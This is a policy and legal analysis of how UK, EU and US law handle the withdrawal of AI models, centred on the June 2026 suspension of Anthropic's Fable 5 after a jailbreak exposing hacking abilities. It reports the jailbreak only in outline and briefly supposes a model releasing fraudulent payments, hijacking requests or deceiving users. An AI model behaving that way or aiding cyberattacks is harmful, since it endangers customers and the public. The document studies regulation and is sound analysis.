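A bank supervisor can make a technology company answer its questions only if the law gives it power over companies that aren't banks. In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave supervisors that power over a small class of suppliers. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee that supplier directly. The Treasury had designated nine companies by the end of November 2026. DORA gives European supervisors a comparable power. Neither the British list nor the European one includes a company whose main business is developing AI models.

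### Why careful banks are not enough

A bank with a good exit plan still can't know what its supplier's other customers will do, and it is usually too small a customer to make the supplier invest in backup systems for all of them. The three regulators warn in supervisory statement SS6/24, the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), that a supplier's interests may not automatically align with its customers'.

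The regulators' larger worry is that one disruption can hit many firms at once and then spread. If a bank can't send its payments, other banks don't receive money they had planned to pay out the same day, and they may run short too. Customers may also start to doubt firms the fault didn't affect. Staff can process payments by hand or find other funding, but confidence is hard to restore, so the regulators consider a loss of confidence the most likely way for an operational failure to cause financial instability.

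They use an AI model as one of their examples. If several firms rely on the same model, it may lead them to buy and sell at the same time, and if its performance deteriorates, they will all make worse decisions. In this example the model keeps running. Withdrawing it would also affect all its users at once, though they would at least know that something had happened.

A large cloud company may run a more resilient service than any of its customers could build, so relying on one supplier is not always dangerous. The Bank of England says the risk to the system also depends on factors such as what the service does, which firms use it and how easily they could replace it.

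Supplier problems were the leading cause of the operational incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2022 and 2023, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (PS16/24, 2024), the policy statement that accompanies SS6/24. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) reports that an outage at a major cloud provider affected numerous financial firms in October 2025.

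### Designation and its duties

The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Under the Act, it must consider how important those services are to essential activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. The process usually starts with a recommendation from a regulator, although the Treasury can act without one. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* estimates that the full process takes about six months.

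Once a supplier is designated, the regulators can make rules for it, demand information from it and from other companies in its group, commission expert reviews, and direct it in writing to do or stop doing something. If it breaks the rules, they can censure it publicly, put conditions on its services or forbid it to serve financial firms. A ban is an awkward punishment, because it would cut those firms off from a service whose loss the regulators are trying to prevent.

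Most of the detailed duties apply only to "systemic third party services", the services whose disruption could threaten the financial system. They begin once the Treasury has designated the supplier, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2024) and the accompanying guidance set these deadlines:

| Duty | First due after designation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Assess its own compliance and report to the regulators | 3 months | Every year, with a copy for customer firms |
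| Test each service in severe but plausible scenarios | 12 months | At least every year |
| Map the people, technology and suppliers behind each service | 12 months | Regular updates |
| Write an incident playbook and rehearse it with a sample of customer firms | 12 months | Rehearsal at least every two years |

The scenario tests resemble those banks run. The supplier assumes a disruption has already happened and checks whether it can restore the service in time. The time limit comes from a "maximum tolerable level of disruption" that the supplier sets for each service and shares with its customers.

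The regulators originally expected suppliers to make this level compatible, as far as possible, with their customers' impact tolerances. Respondents to the consultation objected that tolerances differ between firms and that a supplier may not know which services depend on it, and the regulators dropped the expectation. A supplier could therefore set a limit of twelve hours for a model that a bank's fraud team can do without for only four. The bank would know about the gap, which would help it plan, but it would have to cover the other eight hours itself.

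A supplier must report a serious incident in three phases. It sends an initial report to the regulators and affected firms as soon as practicable, covering what has failed, the cause if known, and how long recovery should take. It sends intermediate reports after any significant change. The final report, due within a reasonable time after the incident is resolved, describes the root causes and the repairs.

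The suspension of Fable 5 illustrates how these reports could help, although the model was too new for British finance to depend on it. The Bank of England says the regulators would expect to hear of an incident that is highly likely to disrupt a service, even before it does. If Fable 5 had been a systemic service, Anthropic should have contacted them once the US government demanded that it take the model down. Access ended at about 3 am in London on a Saturday, so an early call could have given banks several hours to bring in staff. But the initial report could not have given a useful recovery time, because the US order applied "until further notice". Anthropic would presumably have sent intermediate reports on 26 and 30 June, when the Commerce Department changed the terms.

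### What the termination rule requires

The regulators' rule on ending a service, called Requirement 8, has the same wording in the PRA's rulebook and in the FCA's *CTPS 4.9 Requirement 8*. A critical third party must have "appropriate measures to respond to a termination" of any of its systemic services, "for any reason". Those measures must include two things:

- arrangements for an "effective, orderly and timely termination" and, where relevant, for moving the service to someone else, who may be the customer firm itself
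- provision for each customer firm to have access to its relevant assets, recover them and get them back, where applicable in an easily accessible format

SS6/24 lists possible reasons for a termination, including insolvency, a corporate reorganisation, an incident from which the supplier cannot recover, and "legal, political, and regulatory issues", which include sanctions and enforcement action. A government order to stop supplying a model would fit easily in this last category.

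Suppliers must write termination plans and give them to customer firms, which can use them for their own exit plans. After a termination, the supplier should give reasonable support during "an appropriate transitional period" and not unduly hinder customers who are moving elsewhere. Its self-assessment should include evidence that it can deliver the service throughout the termination and the transition. The banks remain responsible for their own stressed exits.

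The Bank of England also agreed with a respondent that suppliers should give adequate warning before discontinuing a service, and said the regulators would reasonably expect notice of such a change. They based this on Fundamental Rule 6, a general duty to be open with regulators, and did not set a number of days.

The return of assets may be the most valuable part of the rule when a cloud company stores a bank's records, but it would accomplish less for a hosted model. The developer could return the bank's files, saved instructions and past conversations, but the bank would still be without the model. The guidance doesn't require a supplier to transfer its intellectual property, or to let others use it, beyond what an orderly termination and transition need. A developer would almost certainly argue that they don't need the model's weights. If it was withdrawing the model for safety, handing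 over the weights would also defeat the purpose.

It is also unclear whether Requirement 8 covers a suspension. The rules define "disruption", which includes the complete unavailability of a service, but they don't define "termination". On 12 June, Anthropic said it was working to restore access, so a lawyer could reasonably have called the withdrawal a disruption, governed by the rules on incidents. That argument would have been harder to make if the withdrawal had lasted a year. It would probably have helped banks most if the developer had treated an open-ended suspension as both a disruption and a termination, and had published its incident reports and started its termination plan on the same day.

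### The nine suppliers designated so far

The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bound nobody for the next eighteen months. The first designations, announced in HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, came into force on 13 July 2026. They covered four cloud companies:

- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL
- Google Cloud EMEA Limited
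- Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited

Their first self-assessments therefore fell due in October. On 17 November the Treasury designated five more suppliers, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*:

- BlackRock Financial Management, Inc.
- Bloomberg L.P.
- Bottomline Technologies Limited
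- Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited
- Form3 UK Limited

These companies are closer to the daily business of finance than the cloud companies. BlackRock, for example, runs Aladdin, a platform other institutions use to manage investments, and Form3 processes payments. The government says it expects the number of designations to stay small.

### Does the regime reach models sold through the clouds?

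Three of the nine designated suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, resold Fable 5 through their clouds before it was withdrawn in June. The designations took effect a month later. Whether the regime now covers such models depends on which of each company's services the authorities have identified as systemic. Neither the Treasury nor the regulators named those services when they announced the designations.

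The rules are broad enough to include a resold model. "Service" covers any information technology service, wherever the supplier carries it out, and a group of connected services can count as one systemic service if a failure in one could bring down others. Amazon Bedrock, which runs Claude models inside AWS's infrastructure, could plausibly count as a systemic service. But if only one model is withdrawn, Bedrock still works and offers the others. AWS could argue that no systemic service has failed unless enough important firms depend on that model.

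If a resold model did qualify, its developer would become a "key nth-party provider", a company in the supply chain that is essential to a systemic service. AWS would have to take reasonable steps to ensure that the developer knew about AWS's duties, cooperated with them and gave the regulators access to relevant information. AWS should also regularly test scenarios in which such a company fails. The regulators could therefore learn a good deal about Anthropic without designating it, though their rules would still bind AWS rather than Anthropic.

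This indirect route would not cover a bank that buys a model directly from its developer. It probably would not cover many customers of Claude Platform on AWS either, because Anthropic operates that service and AWS only bills for it. A reseller also can't keep a model available if the developer or a government lawfully requires the reseller to stop offering it.

Fundamental Rule 6 applies even if the model isn't systemic, because it covers all of a critical third party's services to financial firms. Under this rule, AWS must tell the regulators about anything they would reasonably expect to be told. This seems to include the sudden loss of a model that several banks were using.

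### The European list

DORA's regime covers only technology suppliers. Three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, designate them under four criteria in Article 31:

- how a large failure at the supplier would affect the stability, continuity or quality of financial services
- how important the firms that rely on it are to the financial system
- how far firms rely on it for critical or important functions
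- how easily firms could substitute another supplier

The authorities worked from registers that financial firms keep of their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They published their first list on 18 November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that it named 19 companies, including cloud, data centre and network providers and financial technology specialists.

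Several of the 19 supply AI models as part of a larger business. Google Cloud sells Google's Gemini models, IBM makes its own Granite models, and AWS and Microsoft sell both their own models and other companies'. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral weren't on the list. DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year, so they could add a developer without a change in the law.

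| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers it can cover | Any kind | Technology suppliers |
| Who designates | The Treasury | The three European supervisory authorities |
| Companies designated | Nine by November 2026 | 19 on the first list |
| Local presence | A UK address for documents | Suppliers from outside the EU need an EU subsidiary |
| Main power over conduct | Binding rules and written directions | Recommendations, after inspections and requests for information |
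| End of a service | The supplier must prepare for it | Mostly left to contracts and firms' exit plans |

One of the European authorities acts as lead overseer for each supplier. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses information or obstructs an inspection risks daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A supplier that receives a recommendation has 60 days to agree to follow it or explain why it won't. If it refuses, national supervisors can eventually make banks suspend or end their use of the service.

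The reach of these powers outside Europe is uncertain. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that supervisors' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. If the US government ordered a withdrawal, the overseer could question an EU subsidiary, but the subsidiary couldn't restore the model if doing so would breach its parent's legal obligations. British regulators would have the same difficulty, though their cooperation agreement with the European authorities could at least spare a supplier from having to tell each of them separately what had happened.

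### Whether to designate AI developers

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first designation decisions "by the end of this year". The Treasury did not promise that these would include an AI developer.

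The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the July designations and said that the government might eventually have to think about bringing "specific AI firms" under the regime. This is considerably milder than the January recommendation. The Treasury has since met the cloud half of that recommendation. It could say it has also met part of the AI half, because Google and Microsoft are major AI companies, but it designated their cloud businesses. The process takes so long that the Treasury could add a specialist AI developer by the end of December only if it had started months ago.

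The Treasury wants to designate "only a small number of third party service providers" whose failure could pose wider risks. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee said in July that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures, and that this made it more important to put the regime into operation. According to the FCA, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor, said that critical suppliers can create "new forms of systemic risk" as firms come to depend on them. Neither the committee nor Breeden called for designating an AI developer in these statements.

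The FCA contributed mainly through the Mills Review, an independent study of AI in retail finance that it commissioned. The review predicts that much critical financial infrastructure will run on AI by 2030 and warns that dependence on a few model providers may become a larger source of risk. It recommends closer coordination between the rules for banks and the rules for critical suppliers. The FCA has indicated that the registers firms must submit from March 2027 will help it identify candidates for designation. For now, the regulators are mostly gathering evidence about which firms depend on which suppliers.

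Waiting is easier to defend if banks can readily replace one model with another. Several companies sell models of similar ability, but a substitute with room for one bank may not have room for all of them at once. Suppose three developers handle 40, 35 and 25 units of British banks' work an hour, and each can take on a fifth more than usual. If the largest fails, the other two can absorb only 12 of its 40 units.

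The withdrawal of a single model is less severe, because the developer stays in business. It can move customers to an older model and run it on the chips the withdrawn model used, as long as the older model doesn't have the same fault. Substitutes are therefore a good argument against treating any one model as critical, but a weaker one against treating its developer as critical. The argument also depends on banks having tested the older model on their own work.

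Another objection is that the regime protects only finance. The regulators oversee a supplier's services to financial firms and have no duty to the hospitals, software companies and shops that may depend on the same model. If capacity were short during a withdrawal, a designated developer would have a legal reason to help banks first, even if others needed help more urgently. Designation also "does not imply any judgement" on a service's quality, security or reliability, as the Treasury wrote to the committee. A bank might still buy a model partly because its developer was designated, though that would not show the model was safe.

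Parliament could deal with AI developers through a more general law. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in AI regulation. Such a power would address danger to the public, which the financial regime was not designed to do, but it wouldn't by itself make anyone plan for customers who depend on a withdrawn model.

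### Could a continuity duty delay a safety withdrawal?

A developer that has promised regulators to restore a service within four hours may hesitate to switch it off for a week. After a precautionary shutdown, it would have to report the incident, explain itself to three regulators and risk public censure. Its staff might therefore look for reasons to believe that a jailbreak was minor.

The rules only partly support this worry. Requirement 8 requires a supplier to prepare for the end of a service but doesn't forbid it from ending one. The definition of disruption also includes a service "not performing as intended", so a model that had begun to release fraudulent payments or hijack other customers' requests would already count as disrupted. Leaving it online wouldn't keep the developer within its limit for disruption.

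Misuse by outsiders is a harder case. When an attacker jailbreaks a model to use it against a power company, the model may still be sorting a bank's fraud alerts correctly, so the bank's disruption begins when the developer withdraws it. Requirement 8 has no exception for safety withdrawals, and its phrase "for any reason" suggests that the developer's preparations must cover them. The regulators' power to give written directions adds some uncertainty, since they could in principle tell a developer to keep serving banks while another authority wanted the model offline. Some of their rules can relieve a supplier in an emergency when it cannot possibly comply, which might help a company under a binding foreign order. Those rules would help less if the developer had acted on its own judgement, because it could have complied by leaving the model running.

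The regulators could remove most of this pressure through guidance. They could say that a developer doesn't breach its duties by withdrawing a model on reasonable safety grounds, provided it has prepared a termination plan, rehearsed it with customers and told the regulators promptly. They could also let the developer define its systemic service as the work the bank needs done, so that switching to a tested older model would count as continuing the service. This would give the developer a reason to maintain a fallback rather than keep a dangerous model online.

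On present evidence, the case for designating a developer immediately is modest. The statutory test requires a threat to the financial system, and in April the Financial Policy Committee did not think firms' use of AI posed one. The case will be much stronger if the 2027 registers show that many important services depend on one developer, particularly through resellers. Any developer could already give its customers a termination plan and rehearse a withdrawal with a few banks. If it did so before it came under a continuity duty, it could find out how long its customers need.

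## Who may order a withdrawal, and under what process

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US government wanted Fable 5 offline and Anthropic wanted to keep it running. The government prevailed that evening because it had a legal power it could use against the company. A provider that decides alone will tend to wait too long because a withdrawal costs it money. A government with emergency powers can act within hours, but it may act for political reasons. A regulator with a statute written for the purpose has to follow a fair procedure, and an attacker can do a lot of damage before that procedure ends.

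### Leaving the decision to the provider

The provider can handle most incidents on its own authority. It has the request logs, employs the people who built the safeguards, and can restrict the model in stages within minutes. Its contracts let it suspend service, so it needs no special law.

A developer's judgement is harder to trust when a lot of money depends on it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing earlier that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. A company in that position has an obvious reason to consider a jailbreak minor. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of doing so. According to his account, described in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the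 model, and the company refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

If the provider alone decides whether to withdraw a model, nobody can overrule it when it is wrong. Anthropic may well have been right about the jailbreak, but officials had little reason to take its word because the company ran the tests itself and picked the outside expert who reviewed the report. It also couldn't know what intelligence agencies knew about who was trying to misuse the model.

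### How export law came to cover access to a model

Congress has not passed a law that lets officials order a hosted model offline on safety grounds. The government used export controls instead. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require licences for exporting goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Until 2026, BIS used these powers on AI almost entirely by controlling chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the controls to the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

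Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order came in an "is informed" letter and covered every foreign national in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

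The order is lawful only if giving someone access to a model counts as an export. A Fable 5 user abroad gets answers but never receives the weights. Commerce had long treated this kind of service as outside its control. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found those opinions still posted on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's power to remote access. The bill suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

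One of the government's two possible replies relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so enough access might amount to handing over the technology. This argument is unconvincing, according to the Harvard Law Review, because the regulations exempt a comparable case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

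Rozenshtein offers a better reply, arguing that an answer that helps someone build or use a cyberattack tool may itself be controlled "technology", and it plainly does reach the user abroad. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, and the order also stopped a Canadian from asking Fable 5 to summarise a lease. To justify a ban that broad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, a point the two sides disputed.

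The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited also fits awkwardly. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on those grounds. Other emergency powers looked no stronger. The law behind most US sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

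No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order, but it dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Such a case would have been hard to win because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on court review of agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the government exceeded its powers or broke the Constitution, not just that the order was unreasonable.

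A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 regulates remote access to computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres using advanced chips need a licence to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule seems to leave open whether sending a prompt to a hosted model is an export.

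### A voluntary scheme backed by an export power

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that described government review of advanced AI as voluntary. It requires agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The voluntary 30-day preview applies to those models, and their developers may also work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get access next.

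The president had dropped a planned 90-day window after industry leaders objected, according to *The Fable Fiasco* from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The executive order says only that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and a later section preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Commerce therefore didn't violate the order, although the institute argues that the order bars mandatory licensing and that the action against Fable 5 imposed it. A developer reading the order in early June could still reasonably have concluded that the decision to release a model was its own.

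The scheme covers only models that are not yet public and provides no procedure for withdrawing one that is. Developers can also decline to take part, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Officials now use the export power to fill both gaps. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the executive order's route (S&P Global, 2026). OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the review can be when a developer that stays out risks an export order just before or after launch.

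### The argument over the June order

The argument for emergency powers is that a government should stop a possible disaster before finishing its investigation. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes this as the cautious course for officials who believe a jailbreak could give foreigners a dangerous capability: "you stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". Officials may also have intelligence that they can't show the company, and they can reverse a mistaken order.

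Defenders of the order also blamed Anthropic's conduct. A senior official cited the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes, said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition shouldn't be surprised when a government believes it. This criticism has some merit, since Anthropic had held back an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. That explains why officials were nervous about the model, but it doesn't show whether this particular jailbreak was dangerous.

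Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected mainly to the process and called for a statutory one that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order did badly on each count. The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. The letter didn't describe the technical problem, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet to get the controls lifted.

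The order also risked delaying repairs to the safeguards because, as Rozenshtein points out, barring Anthropic's foreign employees could have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix them.

Few people inside the government had to agree to the order. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review the application too. Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval, and that no such review took place. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own risk assessment, and that CAISI, the testing centre within Commerce, makes such assessments. The government hasn't published the one behind this decision, so outsiders can't check whether it supported a shutdown.

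Many people suspected the order was politically motivated, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But the Commerce Department lifted the controls in under three weeks, after technical talks, which is hard to explain if the aim was only to punish the company.

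The most serious objection to this kind of process is that the motive behind an order may never become clear. An honest order and a vindictive one would both arrive as a confidential letter to one company, with few reasons and no published criteria. R Street Institute warns that any future administration can use the same tool against any developer. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the department was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

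### Dependence on a foreign switch

A customer in London or Toronto has even less protection, because it can't vote for the government that gives the order. Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that by 17 June European and Canadian leaders were expressing alarm that a US decision could cut off their countries' projects. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, which cites the Associated Press, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, raised concerns about the concentration of AI. It also notes that BIS's AI rules have no mechanism for exempting allies. The EU had not yet formally responded to the order.

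Britain and Canada share intelligence with the United States, yet the order treated their citizens the same as Chinese citizens. Ball found this absurd from an administration that favoured selling advanced chips to China. The R Street Institute expects the episode to encourage other countries to build their own models or find other suppliers. That would protect them from an American order, though they might have to use weaker models for some years.

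Foreign customers may fare worse under a similar order in future. In June, Americans lost Fable 5 as well, so American businesses also had reason to want it back quickly. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can check nationality reliably, it could obey such an order by cutting off only foreigners. That would do much less damage overall, but fewer people in the United States would have a reason to press for the model's return.

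### What the EU and the American states allow

The EU has the closest thing to a power designed for ordering such withdrawals. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission's enforcement powers over these models have applied since 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 came back. The Act uses "withdrawal" for keeping a system from reaching the market and "recall" for taking it back from existing users or disabling it for them, so Anthropic's action in June would have been closer to a recall.

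The Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It may then open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A provider that refuses a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

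Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. If that period had started on 12 June, it would have ended on 26 June, the day Commerce began letting organisations use Mythos 5 again. Ten working days is too long when misuse doubles every hour, so the rules allow the Commission to act first in urgent cases and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards. The Commission has barely had time to use these powers, so we can only guess how fast it would act.

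Article 20 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider that has reason to think its system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. If a company builds a hiring tool on Claude, this duty would usually fall on that company, even though Anthropic controls the underlying model. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay them, until December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools.

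American state laws mostly require developers to provide information. California's SB 53 gives a large developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law appears to expressly authorize a state official to order a model offline, though a prompt report could lead someone else, such as a federal agency, to act.

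### A statute that allows fast orders and fast appeals

Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a federal power to stop dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wants an agency able to block or pull models, and that he points to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service. The company's proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply to a model only if both of these conditions hold:

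- its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations
- its developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development

Qualified outside evaluators would review each developer's testing for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The government could block or deter a deployment that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would rise with repeated violations. Anthropic says the full text pairs the agency's authority with "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards against too much discretion.

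Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to protect its own dominance. The thresholds partly answer this by exempting small start-ups. But a company growing towards $500 million in revenue would face the cost of outside evaluation just as it began to compete with Anthropic, so the accusation isn't baseless. The proposal also deals mainly with whether a model should be released. A jailbreak found three days after launch needs a decision within hours, and an agency that spends years reviewing aircraft designs would be a poor model for that.

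Aviation law, however, has a faster procedure for emergencies. The FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate with immediate effect. The holder then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether the emergency justified skipping the usual appeal. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. Under the same timetable, Anthropic could have challenged the June order by the evening of 14 June and had an answer by 19 June, eleven days before Commerce lifted the controls.

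A reviewer would need technical staff and clearance to see secret evidence. Five days should be enough to test whether one jailbreak gives attackers anything new, though perhaps not to find out why a model has started deceiving its users. If the cause is still unknown, the reviewer could leave the order in place while tests continue. The important features are that the order takes effect at once, that officials have to give reasons to someone outside their own department, and that the order lapses if the reasons are poor. This process would have suited both sides better than the one they had in June. The government could still have stopped Fable 5 that Friday, and Anthropic would have had someone other than the Commerce Department to persuade.

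Congress could create such a procedure through the AI Kill Switch Act or a separate bill. Without new legislation, Commerce could at least publish its criteria. Mayer Brown suggests using an existing temporary category on the export control list to specify which technical abilities worry the government, so developers could know before launch whether their model was likely to be affected.

### Who pays for the customer's loss

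Legion claimed in its complaint that it had a "contractual right and license to access and use" Fable 5 and that the model was "integral" to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion may have overstated how far anyone could rely on a three-day-old model, but its claim raises a fair question about what protection a contract gives customers when a government orders the provider to stop.

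A customer's contractual claim for losses from a withdrawal is probably not worth much. The standard business terms that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 left most of the loss with the customer. Anthropic's terms let the company suspend service if the law prohibited it from supplying the customer, and disclaimed liability for losses from a suspension. OpenAI's terms allowed suspension when the law required it or to prevent a credible risk of harm, which would cover many withdrawals made on the company's own judgement. Both excluded lost profits and capped most claims at the fees the customer had paid over the previous 12 months.

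If a small software company pays $5,000 a month for a model and loses a $200,000 contract because the model is withdrawn, the exclusion of lost profits would probably defeat its claim. Even without that exclusion, it could recover at most $60,000, and a customer who had signed up a week before the withdrawal might recover almost nothing.

Service guarantees don't help much either. OpenAI has advertised 99.9% uptime to customers who reserve capacity, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. But such guarantees usually pay in credits against later bills and exclude events outside the provider's reasonable control. A government order is a clear example of such an event. If the provider withdraws a model voluntarily, the customer has a better argument, unless the contract also exempts safety withdrawals.

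Making the provider pay for all its customers' losses would be a mistake, because that would give it another reason to leave a dangerous model running. Refunding prepaid fees for the withdrawn model is more sensible, since the provider shouldn't profit from a service it isn't supplying and the amount is small enough not to affect the decision to withdraw. Large customers may be able to negotiate more, such as help moving to a fallback or prompt notice of any government demand that the provider may lawfully disclose.

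Customers can also have their own legal duties, and they pay for the work of meeting them. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company whose internal tools pass foreign employees' requests to a controlled model may need to block or reroute those requests. It advises companies to check whether a supplier still sends traffic to a suspended model, and to record when they stopped using the model and what they used instead.

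Legion sued the government to have the order lifted. If it had won, it would have got the model back, but the kind of court ruling it sought doesn't compensate anyone for the days already lost.

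## Does withdrawal remove the danger?

Fable 5's customers lost a working tool so that the public would be safer. Whether the public was safer depends on what the people who would have misused the model did instead. Someone who wants to break into a company's network is unlikely to give up because one model has gone offline.

The safety gain from a withdrawal is the harm to expect with the model available, minus the harm to expect once it is gone and its users have moved elsewhere. Suppose misusers would do harm M with the model. After the withdrawal, a share s of them switch to another tool, with which they do a fraction r of the harm they would have done. Defenders lose the model too, and attacks they would otherwise have prevented add harm D. Then:

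safety gain = M(1 − s × r) − D

If M is 100 units, 90% of misusers switch and the substitute is a fifth as useful to them (r = 0.2), the withdrawal prevents 82 units of harm before subtracting D, the loss to defenders. If the substitute is 95% as useful, the withdrawal prevents only 14.5 units, and a loss of 20 units to defenders would leave the public worse off. The ratio r can exceed 1 if the substitute has weaker safeguards.

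In June 2026, the two sides disagreed mainly about r. An administration official said that no other company's model reached the bar Mythos had set, which implies a low r. Anthropic said that other models could do everything in Amazon's report.

### Anthropic's comparison tests

Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report and announced on 30 June that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. These included its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The eight it listed include GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic had already said on 12 June that other models found the flaws "without requiring a bypass", so someone who switched to those models to misuse them wouldn't have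 needed a jailbreak.

So r was about 1 for the behaviour Amazon's researchers demonstrated. Anyone who wanted those results could have got them from Kimi K2.7, which nobody can withdraw.

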